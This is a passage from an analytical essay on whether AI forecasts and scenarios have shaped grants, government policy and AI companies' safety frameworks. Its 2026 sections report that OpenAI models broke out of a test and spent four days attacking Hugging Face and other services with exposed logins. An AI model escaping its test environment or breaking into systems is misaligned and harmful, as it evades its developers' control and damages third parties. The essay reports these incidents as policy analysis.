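Eli Lifland, another of the Samotsvety forecasters, has moved away from crowd forecasts. In 2024 he wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants looked much less valuable than its AI safety grants, and that Metaculus and INFER had shown little public impact for their cost. By 2026 he was much more excited about deep analysis, such as *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, and Open Philanthropy's own reports on the future of AI. He thought such work introduces new ways of thinking about a problem, and that its value doesn't depend on particular numbers. He still runs a yearly survey of AI forecasts, but he uses it to learn who predicts well and whether progress is faster than people expected, not to guide important decisions directly. He also expects crowd forecasts to become more useful as very powerful AI gets closer, because the important questions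 will be easier to state precisely.

### The tournament and the benchmark call

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Subject experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. According to Rosenberg, the tournament partly inspired Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks, and people told FRI that it had played a role in how the call was conceived and launched.

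Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a later call for related work, dates the benchmark call to November 2023. The earlier call invited researchers to build tests for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser. It offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million. By the time the call closed in July 2024, Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million.

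The text of the call supports part of Rosenberg's account. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle whether AI agents would soon transform the economy or cause catastrophes, and it cited the tournament in two footnotes. The tournament's participants had broadly agreed on how quickly scores on existing benchmarks would rise, but disagreed about the dangers. If sceptics and worried experts expect the same score on a maths test, the score can't show which group is right. Researchers would need to design tests on which the two groups expected different results.

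The other footnote cites early evidence that harder and more realistic tests can change people's minds. The evidence comes from a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023, in which sceptical and concerned participants looked for the sources of their disagreement. FRI later published it as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

Open Philanthropy drew on a pattern in the forecasts, so it did not need any single probability to be right. This mattered because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no evidence that the tournament's combined forecasts beat simple extrapolation of past trends. The forecasts helped the funder define a problem, which Weiss calls conceptual use.

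It is harder to say whether the tournament changed the grants. The call gives more space to other motives, including the surprising abilities of GPT-4, published criticism of existing benchmarks, and informal conversations with AI researchers. Open Philanthropy would probably have funded new benchmarks for these reasons anyway, perhaps with less emphasis on resolving disagreements between experts. Ezra Karger, lead author of the tournament report, also commented on a draft of the call, so the citations do not show that the tournament persuaded people with no connection to it.

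The tournament also had a more direct effect on funding, by encouraging spending on more forecasting. Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) excluded forecasting projects from its benchmark call and named the tournament as an example of what it would not fund there. But in a companion call on the effects of language models, it invited proposals for more expert forecasts, particularly conditional ones, and named the tournament as a model.

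People disagree about whether the benchmark money did any good. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a benchmark of how well AI agents do software engineering. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that the money went to a professor who was developing such agents, and so could speed up the technology Open Philanthropy was worried about. Open Philanthropy had considered this danger before launching the call and judged that the benefits were larger. It evidently still thought the approach worthwhile in February 2025, when it opened a broader call for work on AI evaluations.

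### Open Philanthropy's own timelines

Some people who doubt the value of prediction markets make an exception for research on AI timelines. One commenter on Marcus's essay suggested that timelines forecasts had changed the AI safety field's priorities, but conceded that particular reports and expert opinions might have mattered much more than markets.

Open Philanthropy produced several such reports itself as part of its "worldview investigations". The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which estimates when training a transformative AI system might become affordable, partly by comparing the computation required with what biological brains and evolution have used. Cotra later oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants for research to clarify the risks of AI, and she drafted most of the benchmark call. Because she was helping to decide where the money went, no one had to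 bring her forecast to a grantmaker's attention.

It is still unclear how much the reports changed the grants. Cotra might have backed the same projects after watching GPT-4 and talking to researchers, without building a model. Open Philanthropy said its worldview informed its AI grantmaking, which is probably true, but a worldview includes judgments about how dangerous AI is and what can be done about it, as well as when it will arrive. To isolate the effect of timelines, we would need to know which grants Open Philanthropy would have made if Cotra's model had produced a much later date.

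In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to enter its AI Worldviews Contest, which asked for new considerations that could affect its views on the timing of transformative AI and the risk of catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000. One winning essay argued that low interest rates meant financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another estimated a less than 1 percent chance that an AI system would deceive its developers by default.

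Open Philanthropy also gave FRI a $75,000 prize for the tournament, as "the best recent challenge" to the funder's views on AI. The praise carries some weight because FRI's results partly tested the funder's own model. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI planned to publish the participants' forecasts of several inputs to Cotra's calculations. However, the funder already had a stake in FRI because in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for FRI's later research, though it had not specifically funded the tournament.

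On the day of the announcement, a reader asked how far the contest had shifted Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that staff held a range of opinions, and that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges "a ton". He added that the contest was meant to find the best challenges to the funder's views, so the winners were naturally more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. Another reader pointed out that five of the six winning essays were about risk and only one was about timing.

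This is unusually candid evidence from a funder, and it counts against the idea that good forecasts and arguments readily change grants. The contest could still have been worth running, because Open Philanthropy could not know beforehand that no entry would change its mind much, and $300,000 in prizes is little compared with its AI grants. The entries may have had little effect because the judges had already weighed the main objections correctly, or because they were too attached to their views. Schukraft also answered too early to know about slower effects, such as a grantmaker remembering an essay a year later when a relevant proposal arrived.

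Another commenter on Marcus's essay gave an example from outside AI, saying that Open Philanthropy's research on cultivated meat had plausibly improved how millions of dollars were spent. The research suggested that growing meat from cells would be harder than many people hoped, which strengthened the case for alternatives such as cage-free campaigns. A reply questioned whether the forecasts had moved people in the right direction. If this commenter is right, the research had a clearer route to influence than most AI timelines do, because it helped donors choose between two specific uses of their money.

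### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on careers that help with the world's most pressing problems. It decides how to spend the donations it receives and influences where thousands of other people work, though it isn't a grantmaker. On March 20, 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the charity would put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well.

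80,000 Hours explicitly described the role of forecasts in its announcement. It thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited the combined forecast on Metaculus, an analysis of the limits to AI growth by the research group Epoch AI, the opinions of insiders at leading AI companies, and a review of the arguments by Convergence Analysis. Some of these sources had their own interests. Company insiders benefit when people expect rapid progress, and the review's author was about to join 80,000 Hours.

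However, 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its career advisers already gave priority to people interested in the subject. Many staff considered AI the top priority before the shift, and one said the organisation had been discussing it for more than a year. Shorter timelines seem to have made the organisation concentrate on a cause it already favoured. The forecasts still pass the counterfactual test if they changed the timing or scale of the shift, but staff might have made the same decision after seeing the rapid progress of AI systems for themselves.

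An earlier decision shows the effect of timelines more clearly. In January 2021, 80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service, which finds promising candidates for employers, because early data suggested that it was less cost-effective than career advice. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) says that it restarted the service in 2023 because it knew more potential candidates, there were more important jobs to fill, and staff thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which favoured programmes that produce results quickly. The invented funder faced a similar choice between fast work and slow field-building. By mid-2025 the service had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements they had helped bring about. But the other two reasons might have been enough to restart the service, and the review does not attribute the change in staff views to any particular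 forecast.

Staff numbers and spending also grew, but much of the growth came before the 2025 announcement.

| 80,000 Hours | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Estimated costs (millions of dollars) | 3.15 | 3.41 | 6.66 | 9.09 | 10.38 |

According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025, the organisation then reached 50 staff, though it may have counted them differently from the earlier figures. It would probably have kept growing without the new strategy, so the total is weak evidence about the effect of timelines.

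The work of 80,000 Hours' staff is better evidence. After the announcement, the web team added a section on AI and wrote about dangers such as AI-enabled seizures of power. The job board's staff spent less time on areas such as global health and animal welfare. The podcast team hired people to release more interviews about AI. A new video team chose *AI 2027* as the subject of its first long film, which had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. 80,000 Hours had decided in mid-2024 to make more videos, before it announced the shift, so the new strategy is a better explanation for the film's subject than for the creation of the video team.

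In 2025, 80,000 Hours analysed its online advertising and found that it was not attracting promising users as cheaply as hoped. It decided to cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to about $1 million. This was the largest budget cut in the review, and it had little to do with AI timelines. The managers already controlled the advertising, so they could act on the analysis by buying less of it. A forecast that AGI might arrive by 2030 made AI work look more urgent, but the managers could not tell from it how much to spend on any particular programme.

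Critics of the new strategy disagreed about what shorter timelines implied. One commenter, who works on AI full-time, argued that AGI could be coming sooner without the evidence that it is an existential threat being any stronger. The commenter also thought that an organisation serving a broad community should not bet so heavily on one cause. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" and said it would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong.

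A commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to promise in advance to return to its broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or AI models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The announcement had set no such thresholds, so it is difficult to tell how much the strategy depends on the forecasts. Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, describes forecasts of AGI moving sharply earlier in 2025 and then later again as the limits of new models became clear. 80,000 Hours kept its strategy, and in May 2026 Arden Koehler announced eight open positions and plans to grow significantly. Keeping the strategy may have been reasonable, since AGI by 2030 could remain plausible even after the forecasts moved back. But 80,000 Hours has not said how late the forecasts would have to move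 before it changed course again.

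## Have AI scenarios and strategy papers changed government policy?

A vice president who believes a forecast still needs agencies, legislators and sometimes foreign governments to cooperate. A document can therefore persuade individual officials without changing any policy, so it matters which of the five steps from reading to a better result the evidence covers.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which a leading American company automates AI research in 2027 and AI then improves so quickly that it soon surpasses people at everything. They wrote a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending, and said that they were trying to predict events, not to recommend a policy.

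Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read it. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but Kokotajlo had just been Douthat's guest, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI (quoted in thezvi's newsletter, *AI #117*).

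That dilemma is central to *AI 2027*, but Douthat had raised the arms race in his question, and people in Washington were already worried about it. Vance disagreed with the scenario about the economy. He expected a "relatively slow pace of change" and compared AI to cash machines, which had not put bank tellers out of work. The interview is good evidence that he read the scenario, but only weak evidence that he believed it. A year later, in a passage about AI's effects on jobs, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his thinking might translate into policy.

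Members of Congress could hear similar predictions without reading *AI 2027*. At a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, testified that "powerful AI" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from the think tank CSET, quotes similar predictions from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *AI 2027* also opens by citing the heads of those companies. If a legislator came to expect AGI soon, the companies, which have a commercial interest in the claim, are at least as likely a source as the scenario.

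The clearest sign of the scenario's standing in Congress came in September 2026, when a Senate subcommittee invited Kokotajlo to testify. His *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* gave about even odds that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, a year or more later than in the story. He had told Lawfare in August that the scenario had gone "mega viral". That popularity may have helped him get the invitation, but he was also a former OpenAI insider, and the subcommittee was investigating OpenAI at the time.

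### What happens if 2027 passes

In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to the scenario to prevent misunderstandings. They explained that 2027 had been their modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later, which few people would guess from the title. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think that AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2028.

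Their follow-up, *AI 2040*, recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. It assumes that without a deal, companies would build superintelligence in 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects it sooner, while his co-author Thomas Larsen's median estimate is 2030.

Marcus, the trader who called forecasting overrated, fears that people in AI safety will end up looking like "the boy who cried wolf". He cited a line set in June 2027, when most humans at the story's fictional company can no longer usefully contribute. Lifland, a co-author, replied that he shared this worry and was very unsure how much damage a missed date would do. He guessed that if that moment came in 2030 instead, many readers would still give the authors some credit, because people had mostly judged the scenario by whether events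 were moving in its direction. He conceded that people might have judged it leniently so far because events had resembled the story.

Some politicians are already wary of dramatic predictions. In September 2026, a senior House Democrat told Solender, in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), that anyone who brings "extreme predictions" usually undermines their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI, because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject.

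### Computing power as a legal threshold

Research on computing power is more likely than *AI 2027* to have shaped the text of laws. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a convenient trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

| Measure | Threshold in operations | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
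| US executive order on AI (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents |

Anyone setting such a threshold needs some idea of how soon developers will cross it. Suppose the threshold is five times the compute used to train the largest existing model. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, a developer will cross the threshold in about 14 months, but if it only doubles, crossing will take about 28 months. Epoch AI measures this growth, so its work was relevant to a question drafters had to answer.

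The best official evidence of influence comes from the EU. The European Commission cites Epoch's research in its published answers to questions about the Act. Those answers explain a finished law, so the citation could be a later justification for a 10²⁵ threshold chosen on other grounds. Epoch also reported working with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in 2023, while negotiators were still settling the text. This makes influence plausible, but the only source for it is Epoch, which doesn't say who proposed the threshold.

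In the American case, Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, including its president, Jason Matheny, had helped draft the executive order's reporting rules. If so, researchers reached the fourth step, action, without having to persuade officials from a distance. But helping to draft the rules doesn't show that they chose the reporting threshold. Officials who only wanted to spare existing products might also have chosen a round number above the largest models of 2023.

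California's SB 53 uses the same threshold as the executive order. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had also used that figure in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. He may well have taken it from the order, in which case SB 53 isn't a second, independent example of research influencing law. President Trump had revoked the order months before California passed SB 53, which suggests that a threshold can stay in use after the policy that introduced it has ended.

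### The controls on chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had been studying the chip supply chain since 2019. One of them, Saif Khan, argued that China depended on equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and that the three countries should restrict exports of it together. Khan then joined the National Security Council, where Tarun Chhabra, also formerly of CSET, ran technology policy.

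Analysis could plausibly have influenced policy through these careers, but the US government was already moving to restrict China's access to chip technology. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines from China, and in 2020 it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many foreign-made chips. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rules mainly by China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. CSET's analysts probably did more to identify what the government could usefully restrict than to persuade it to impose restrictions. That would still be instrumental use of strategic analysis, but it would not have required a forecast of AI progress.

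In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the House Select Committee that two think tanks had estimated that 100,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China the previous year. The chairman, John Moolenaar, then asked him about the Chip Security Act, a bill requiring location checks on chips. Beall cited the study again in support of the bill, but this time he said that "over 100,000" chips had reached China and did not call the number an estimate. Moolenaar had already introduced the bill, so in the hearing the study supported a position he already held, which Weiss would call tactical use.

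### Congress in 2026

Congress had much more to react to in 2026. A group of lawmakers met in the spring to discuss AI, and many were anxious about Claude Mythos, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because it appeared able to hack major institutions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

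Legislators cited the attack when they asked for new rules. Senator Maria Cantwell used it to argue for federal testing of AI, as the Senate Commerce Committee reported. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu, argues for a compulsory off switch by recounting how OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four services. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act that month, with independent audits and incident reporting for the largest developers. Obernolte gave a more general reason, that AI "is advancing rapidly", and named no forecast when quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

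In September, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after four months, posted that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and several current employees agreed. Solender reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), describes lawmakers as "jolted awake", but notes that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already preparing a bill before Coxon's post.

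The same week, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he repeated a claim by three Anthropic researchers that AI has a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. However, Hawley wrote that he was launching the investigation in response to OpenAI's own findings about the Hugging Face attack, so he would probably have done so without the 10 percent figure. The figure did help him explain why a break-in at one website deserved the Senate's attention.

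Campaigners also relied mainly on events. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards. Their letter cites the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts but doesn't name a forecast. In its title, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* also attributes Congress's focus on AI to events.

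Incidents explain the timing of these proposals better than their content. The clearest example is Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams describes it as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but it would ban systems that can surpass human cognition or overthrow governments, and nobody has built such a system. Sanders's office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison. A legislator who had heard only about the Hugging Face attack might have proposed better cybersecurity. Proposing a ban on superintelligence requires already believing that companies could build it, an idea that forecasters, philosophers and the companies themselves had spread for years. This looks like conceptual use, although no one can say how much of it came from any particular document.

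*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December there were three major frontier AI bills, all of which would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That resembles Kokotajlo's plea to the Senate two months earlier to "pace the frontier", but he attributed the phrase to the heads of AI companies, and the resemblance is poor evidence that he influenced the draft. None of the three bills had become law, so their effect on safety is unknown.

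The White House moved faster, unveiling a Super Intelligence Force in early October led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). The task force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The task force's name comes from the vocabulary of long-range AI forecasting. The White House created it only weeks after the July attack and the September warnings, which suggests it was a response to them, but the timing alone can't rule out other causes.

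Chinese writing similarly mixes claims about current AI with older theory. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The second warning depends on a much older theory that AI capable of improving itself could rapidly outstrip people. The essay is evidence that this theory now has a place in official Chinese debate, but not that *AI 2027* or any other forecast put it there. An essay in a party journal is also still several steps from a regulation.

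### Expertise built for later

Even if crises determine when governments act, years of strategy research might still affect what they do. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and later joined Google DeepMind, made this argument in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). He criticises what he calls the product model, in which a study's value comes from someone using its findings, because researchers can rarely predict which questions will matter when an important decision arrives. In his field-building model, most of the value comes from the work's lasting results, such as people who understand the subject, have credibility and know those in charge.

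Ajeya Cotra's career is a good example. She built Open Philanthropy's 2020 timelines model, and in 2026 she took part in an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Sanders then invited her to brief senators privately on September 16, alongside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the campaigner Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Her work on the model could have been useful even if no senator had read it. Khan's move from CSET to the National Security Council is a stronger example, since he joined the government before it issued the chip controls.

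Dafoe's theory is hard to test because almost any unread paper might have taught its author something. Its supporters could also pick out the researchers who later advised governments and ignore the rest. A fairer test would be to list the people doing strategy research in a given year, count how many had advised on a major decision five years later, and check whether their advice differed from what a capable newcomer would have given. The theory would be weaker if officials in a crisis mostly turned to other people, or if the researchers only repeated what was already in the news.

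Events in September 2026 are some evidence against Dafoe's claim. Coxon, who had spent four months at Anthropic, influenced Congress more visibly in a week than most strategy researchers have in years. Lawmakers seem to have listened because he came from inside a leading company and gave up his equity to speak. But his post said little about what to do, and in the following weeks senators sought out Cotra and Kokotajlo. A weaker version of Dafoe's claim could still be true, in which other people get the government's attention and researchers help it decide how to respond.

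Well-placed experts can also promote their funders' priorities. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Open Philanthropy funded more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article raises the concern that these fellows lead policymakers to focus on AI catastrophe at the expense of other problems, and may benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. If that concern is justified, the policy changes that come from field-building may not be improvements.

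### Stories and probabilities

Vivid stories may persuade officials more than calibrated probabilities, which match how often events actually happen. At the 2025 House hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to explain AI that escapes human control, and then said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The median forecast from a forecasting tournament probably would not have made such an impression.

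There is experimental evidence for this from outside AI. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe asking professional forecasters and planners in 1982 about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their average estimate was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. Their average was 0.47 percent, although the second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes it. An explanation of how the suspension could happen made it seem more probable.

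Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. Scenarios can still be useful for planning, but an official who finds one convincing because of its detail is making the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman found.

The AI cases don't show that stories always influence policymakers more than numbers do. Hawley quoted a probability of 10 percent, although much lower estimates were available. The median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The 10 percent figure was more alarming, concerned the next decade and came from people building the technology, any of which might explain its appeal. The EU's threshold also required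 a specific number, 10²⁵, which a story about rogue AI could not have supplied.

Forecasts that are influential but inaccurate can do harm. Suppose the invented funder correctly estimates a 30 percent chance of powerful AI coming soon, but a gripping scenario pushes the estimate up to 55 percent. The funder will switch from field-building, worth 65 units, to fast work, whose true expected benefit is only 44. The scenario passes the counterfactual test but reduces the expected benefit by 21 units. Anyone who pays for forecasts according to how many officials read or repeat them would count this as a success.

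Officials can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by asking how much a proposal depends on the forecast's date. Kokotajlo asked the Senate for more transparency from AI companies and for a cut in the share of computing power they spend on AI research and development, from about half to perhaps 10 percent. Better transparency would be useful whether companies automate AI research in 2028 or 2038. A cut that deep could mean a decade of slower research if the danger is ten years further off than he thinks, so the case for it depends much more on his forecast being right.

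## Do AI companies act on forecasts?

AI companies have two advantages over governments in using forecasts. They see their own models months before anyone else does, and their executives can postpone a training run without asking a legislature. Several have also published frontier safety frameworks, which contain specific promises that a forecast could change.

### From a forecast to a safeguard

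Suppose a company decides that it needs stronger safeguards before any of its models can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Its forecasters see a 10 percent chance that a model will cross that threshold within 6 months and a 50 percent chance within 14 months, and the safeguards take 5 months to build. (These numbers are invented.) If the company will accept a 10 percent risk of being late, it has to start within a month. If it plans around the median, it can wait 9 months, but the risk of being late rises to 50 percent. The early end of the forecast matters more here than the median, which people usually quote.

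Companies can also build a safety margin into their tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, the company's best score rises by 5 points a month, and the company tests every four months. A model could gain 20 points between tests, so the company should treat 80 as an alarm. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the company should either lower the alarm to 60 or keep it at 80 and test every two months.

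AI companies most need forecasts for models that could be dangerous before release, because someone might steal them or because they might do damage during training. If a model would be dangerous only after release, a company could manage without forecasts by testing every finished model and releasing none until its safeguards were ready. A surprising test result might then delay the release and reduce revenue, but it wouldn't endanger the public.

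### What three companies promise

The blog post *Powerful Predictions*, a survey of who uses AI forecasts, found more forecasting in Anthropic's framework than in OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. At the time, Anthropic informally predicted how much its models would improve between rounds of testing, and hoped to make the predictions good enough to help judge risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their frameworks, and the comparison no longer holds.

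Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, doesn't commit the company to estimating when its models will cross a threshold, but expectations still matter to its threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, if normal progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9 each year, double progress multiplies it by 81, which is two years' worth in one. Because expecting this rate is enough, an internal forecast could trigger the threshold before anyone had measured a full year of faster progress. Anthropic would then have to get an outside review of its risk report if the public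 version left out important information.

The July revision settled a difficult case. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back up to 9. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before and might continue at the same pace. That reasoning is defensible, but Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also makes the forecast itself and would take on the extra duties if the forecast were high.

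Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on alarms like the score of 80. The company sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment, and it may lower them or test more often if progress speeds up. After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to the dangerous level and draw up a response plan. If they judge that it is still far off, they may plan only to move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company in a hurry could use the same rule to put off safeguards. Google DeepMind also says it may wait until a model reaches the dangerous level to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always tell in advance which ones will be suitable.

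OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties some safeguards to forecasts. It distinguishes "High" capabilities, which increase existing dangers, from "Critical" ones, which create new kinds of danger. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross either threshold, even before formally deciding that it has. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the model needs extra safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI doesn't specify who makes these forecasts, how likely a crossing has to be, or by what date the safeguards must be ready, so even a forecaster who was right would have no rule to cite if managers decided to wait.

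Outside assessors have found the frameworks generally weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared them with the assurance that other high-risk industries provide. The median company scored 18 percent, and a company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored only 54 percent. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since then, so their scores may have changed.

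### Europe's forecasting duty

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more demanding. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Each signatory that develops the most capable models must define tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

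The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees the estimates. Companies must give it unredacted access to their frameworks within five business days of confirming them, and must date and explain every update. Before putting a new model on the market, they must also describe how they plan to develop it over the next six months and how later models may differ. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it would sign, despite its concern that the rules could slow AI in Europe. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how it meets the Code and California's law.

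A company doesn't break the Code's rules on frameworks just by forecasting a date incorrectly. It must keep the information current and review its framework at least once a year, but it doesn't have to score its old forecasts. Samwald and colleagues also specify that regulators should treat information about future developments as subject to change. This leniency makes sense because companies that feared punishment for a missed date would probably give ranges too wide to be useful.

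Under the Code, a company that can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable must take measures before going ahead, such as restricting the release or adding safeguards. Its safety margin must also allow for improvements after testing. These duties give companies some reason to forecast a late date for such risks, since an early one could commit them to expensive work. The companies also define their own risk tiers, so they influence both the forecast and the event that would prove it wrong.

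The AI Office could still learn a lot by comparing each company's dated estimates with what happened. If a company repeatedly reached new tiers a year before it expected to, officials would have good reason to ask for a larger safety margin. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models, so few such comparisons are possible yet. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises that for companies that have signed the Code, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow it.

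In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that an outside body, rather than the companies, build AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate, for example, the chance of a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company deployed its planned models, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. This would remove much of the companies' discretion, but it would be hard to know whether the estimates were accurate. If the forecasters put the chance of disaster at 2 percent and no disaster happens, that outcome would be almost as likely with a true risk of 5 percent as with one of 0.1 percent.

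### OpenAI slows down

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed training and strengthened its safeguards, partly because of the capabilities it expected its models to gain. The events that led to this began when its models attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. A few weeks later, early tests suggested that a different model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

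| 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack | Its models had broken out of a test | Paused research runs in which models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and some training for two weeks |
| August 7 | Tests and expert opinion could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored the model more closely |
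| August 18 | Internal research was progressing quickly | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| August 28 | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Further tests had put Astra at the Critical level | Judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | | Released Astra |

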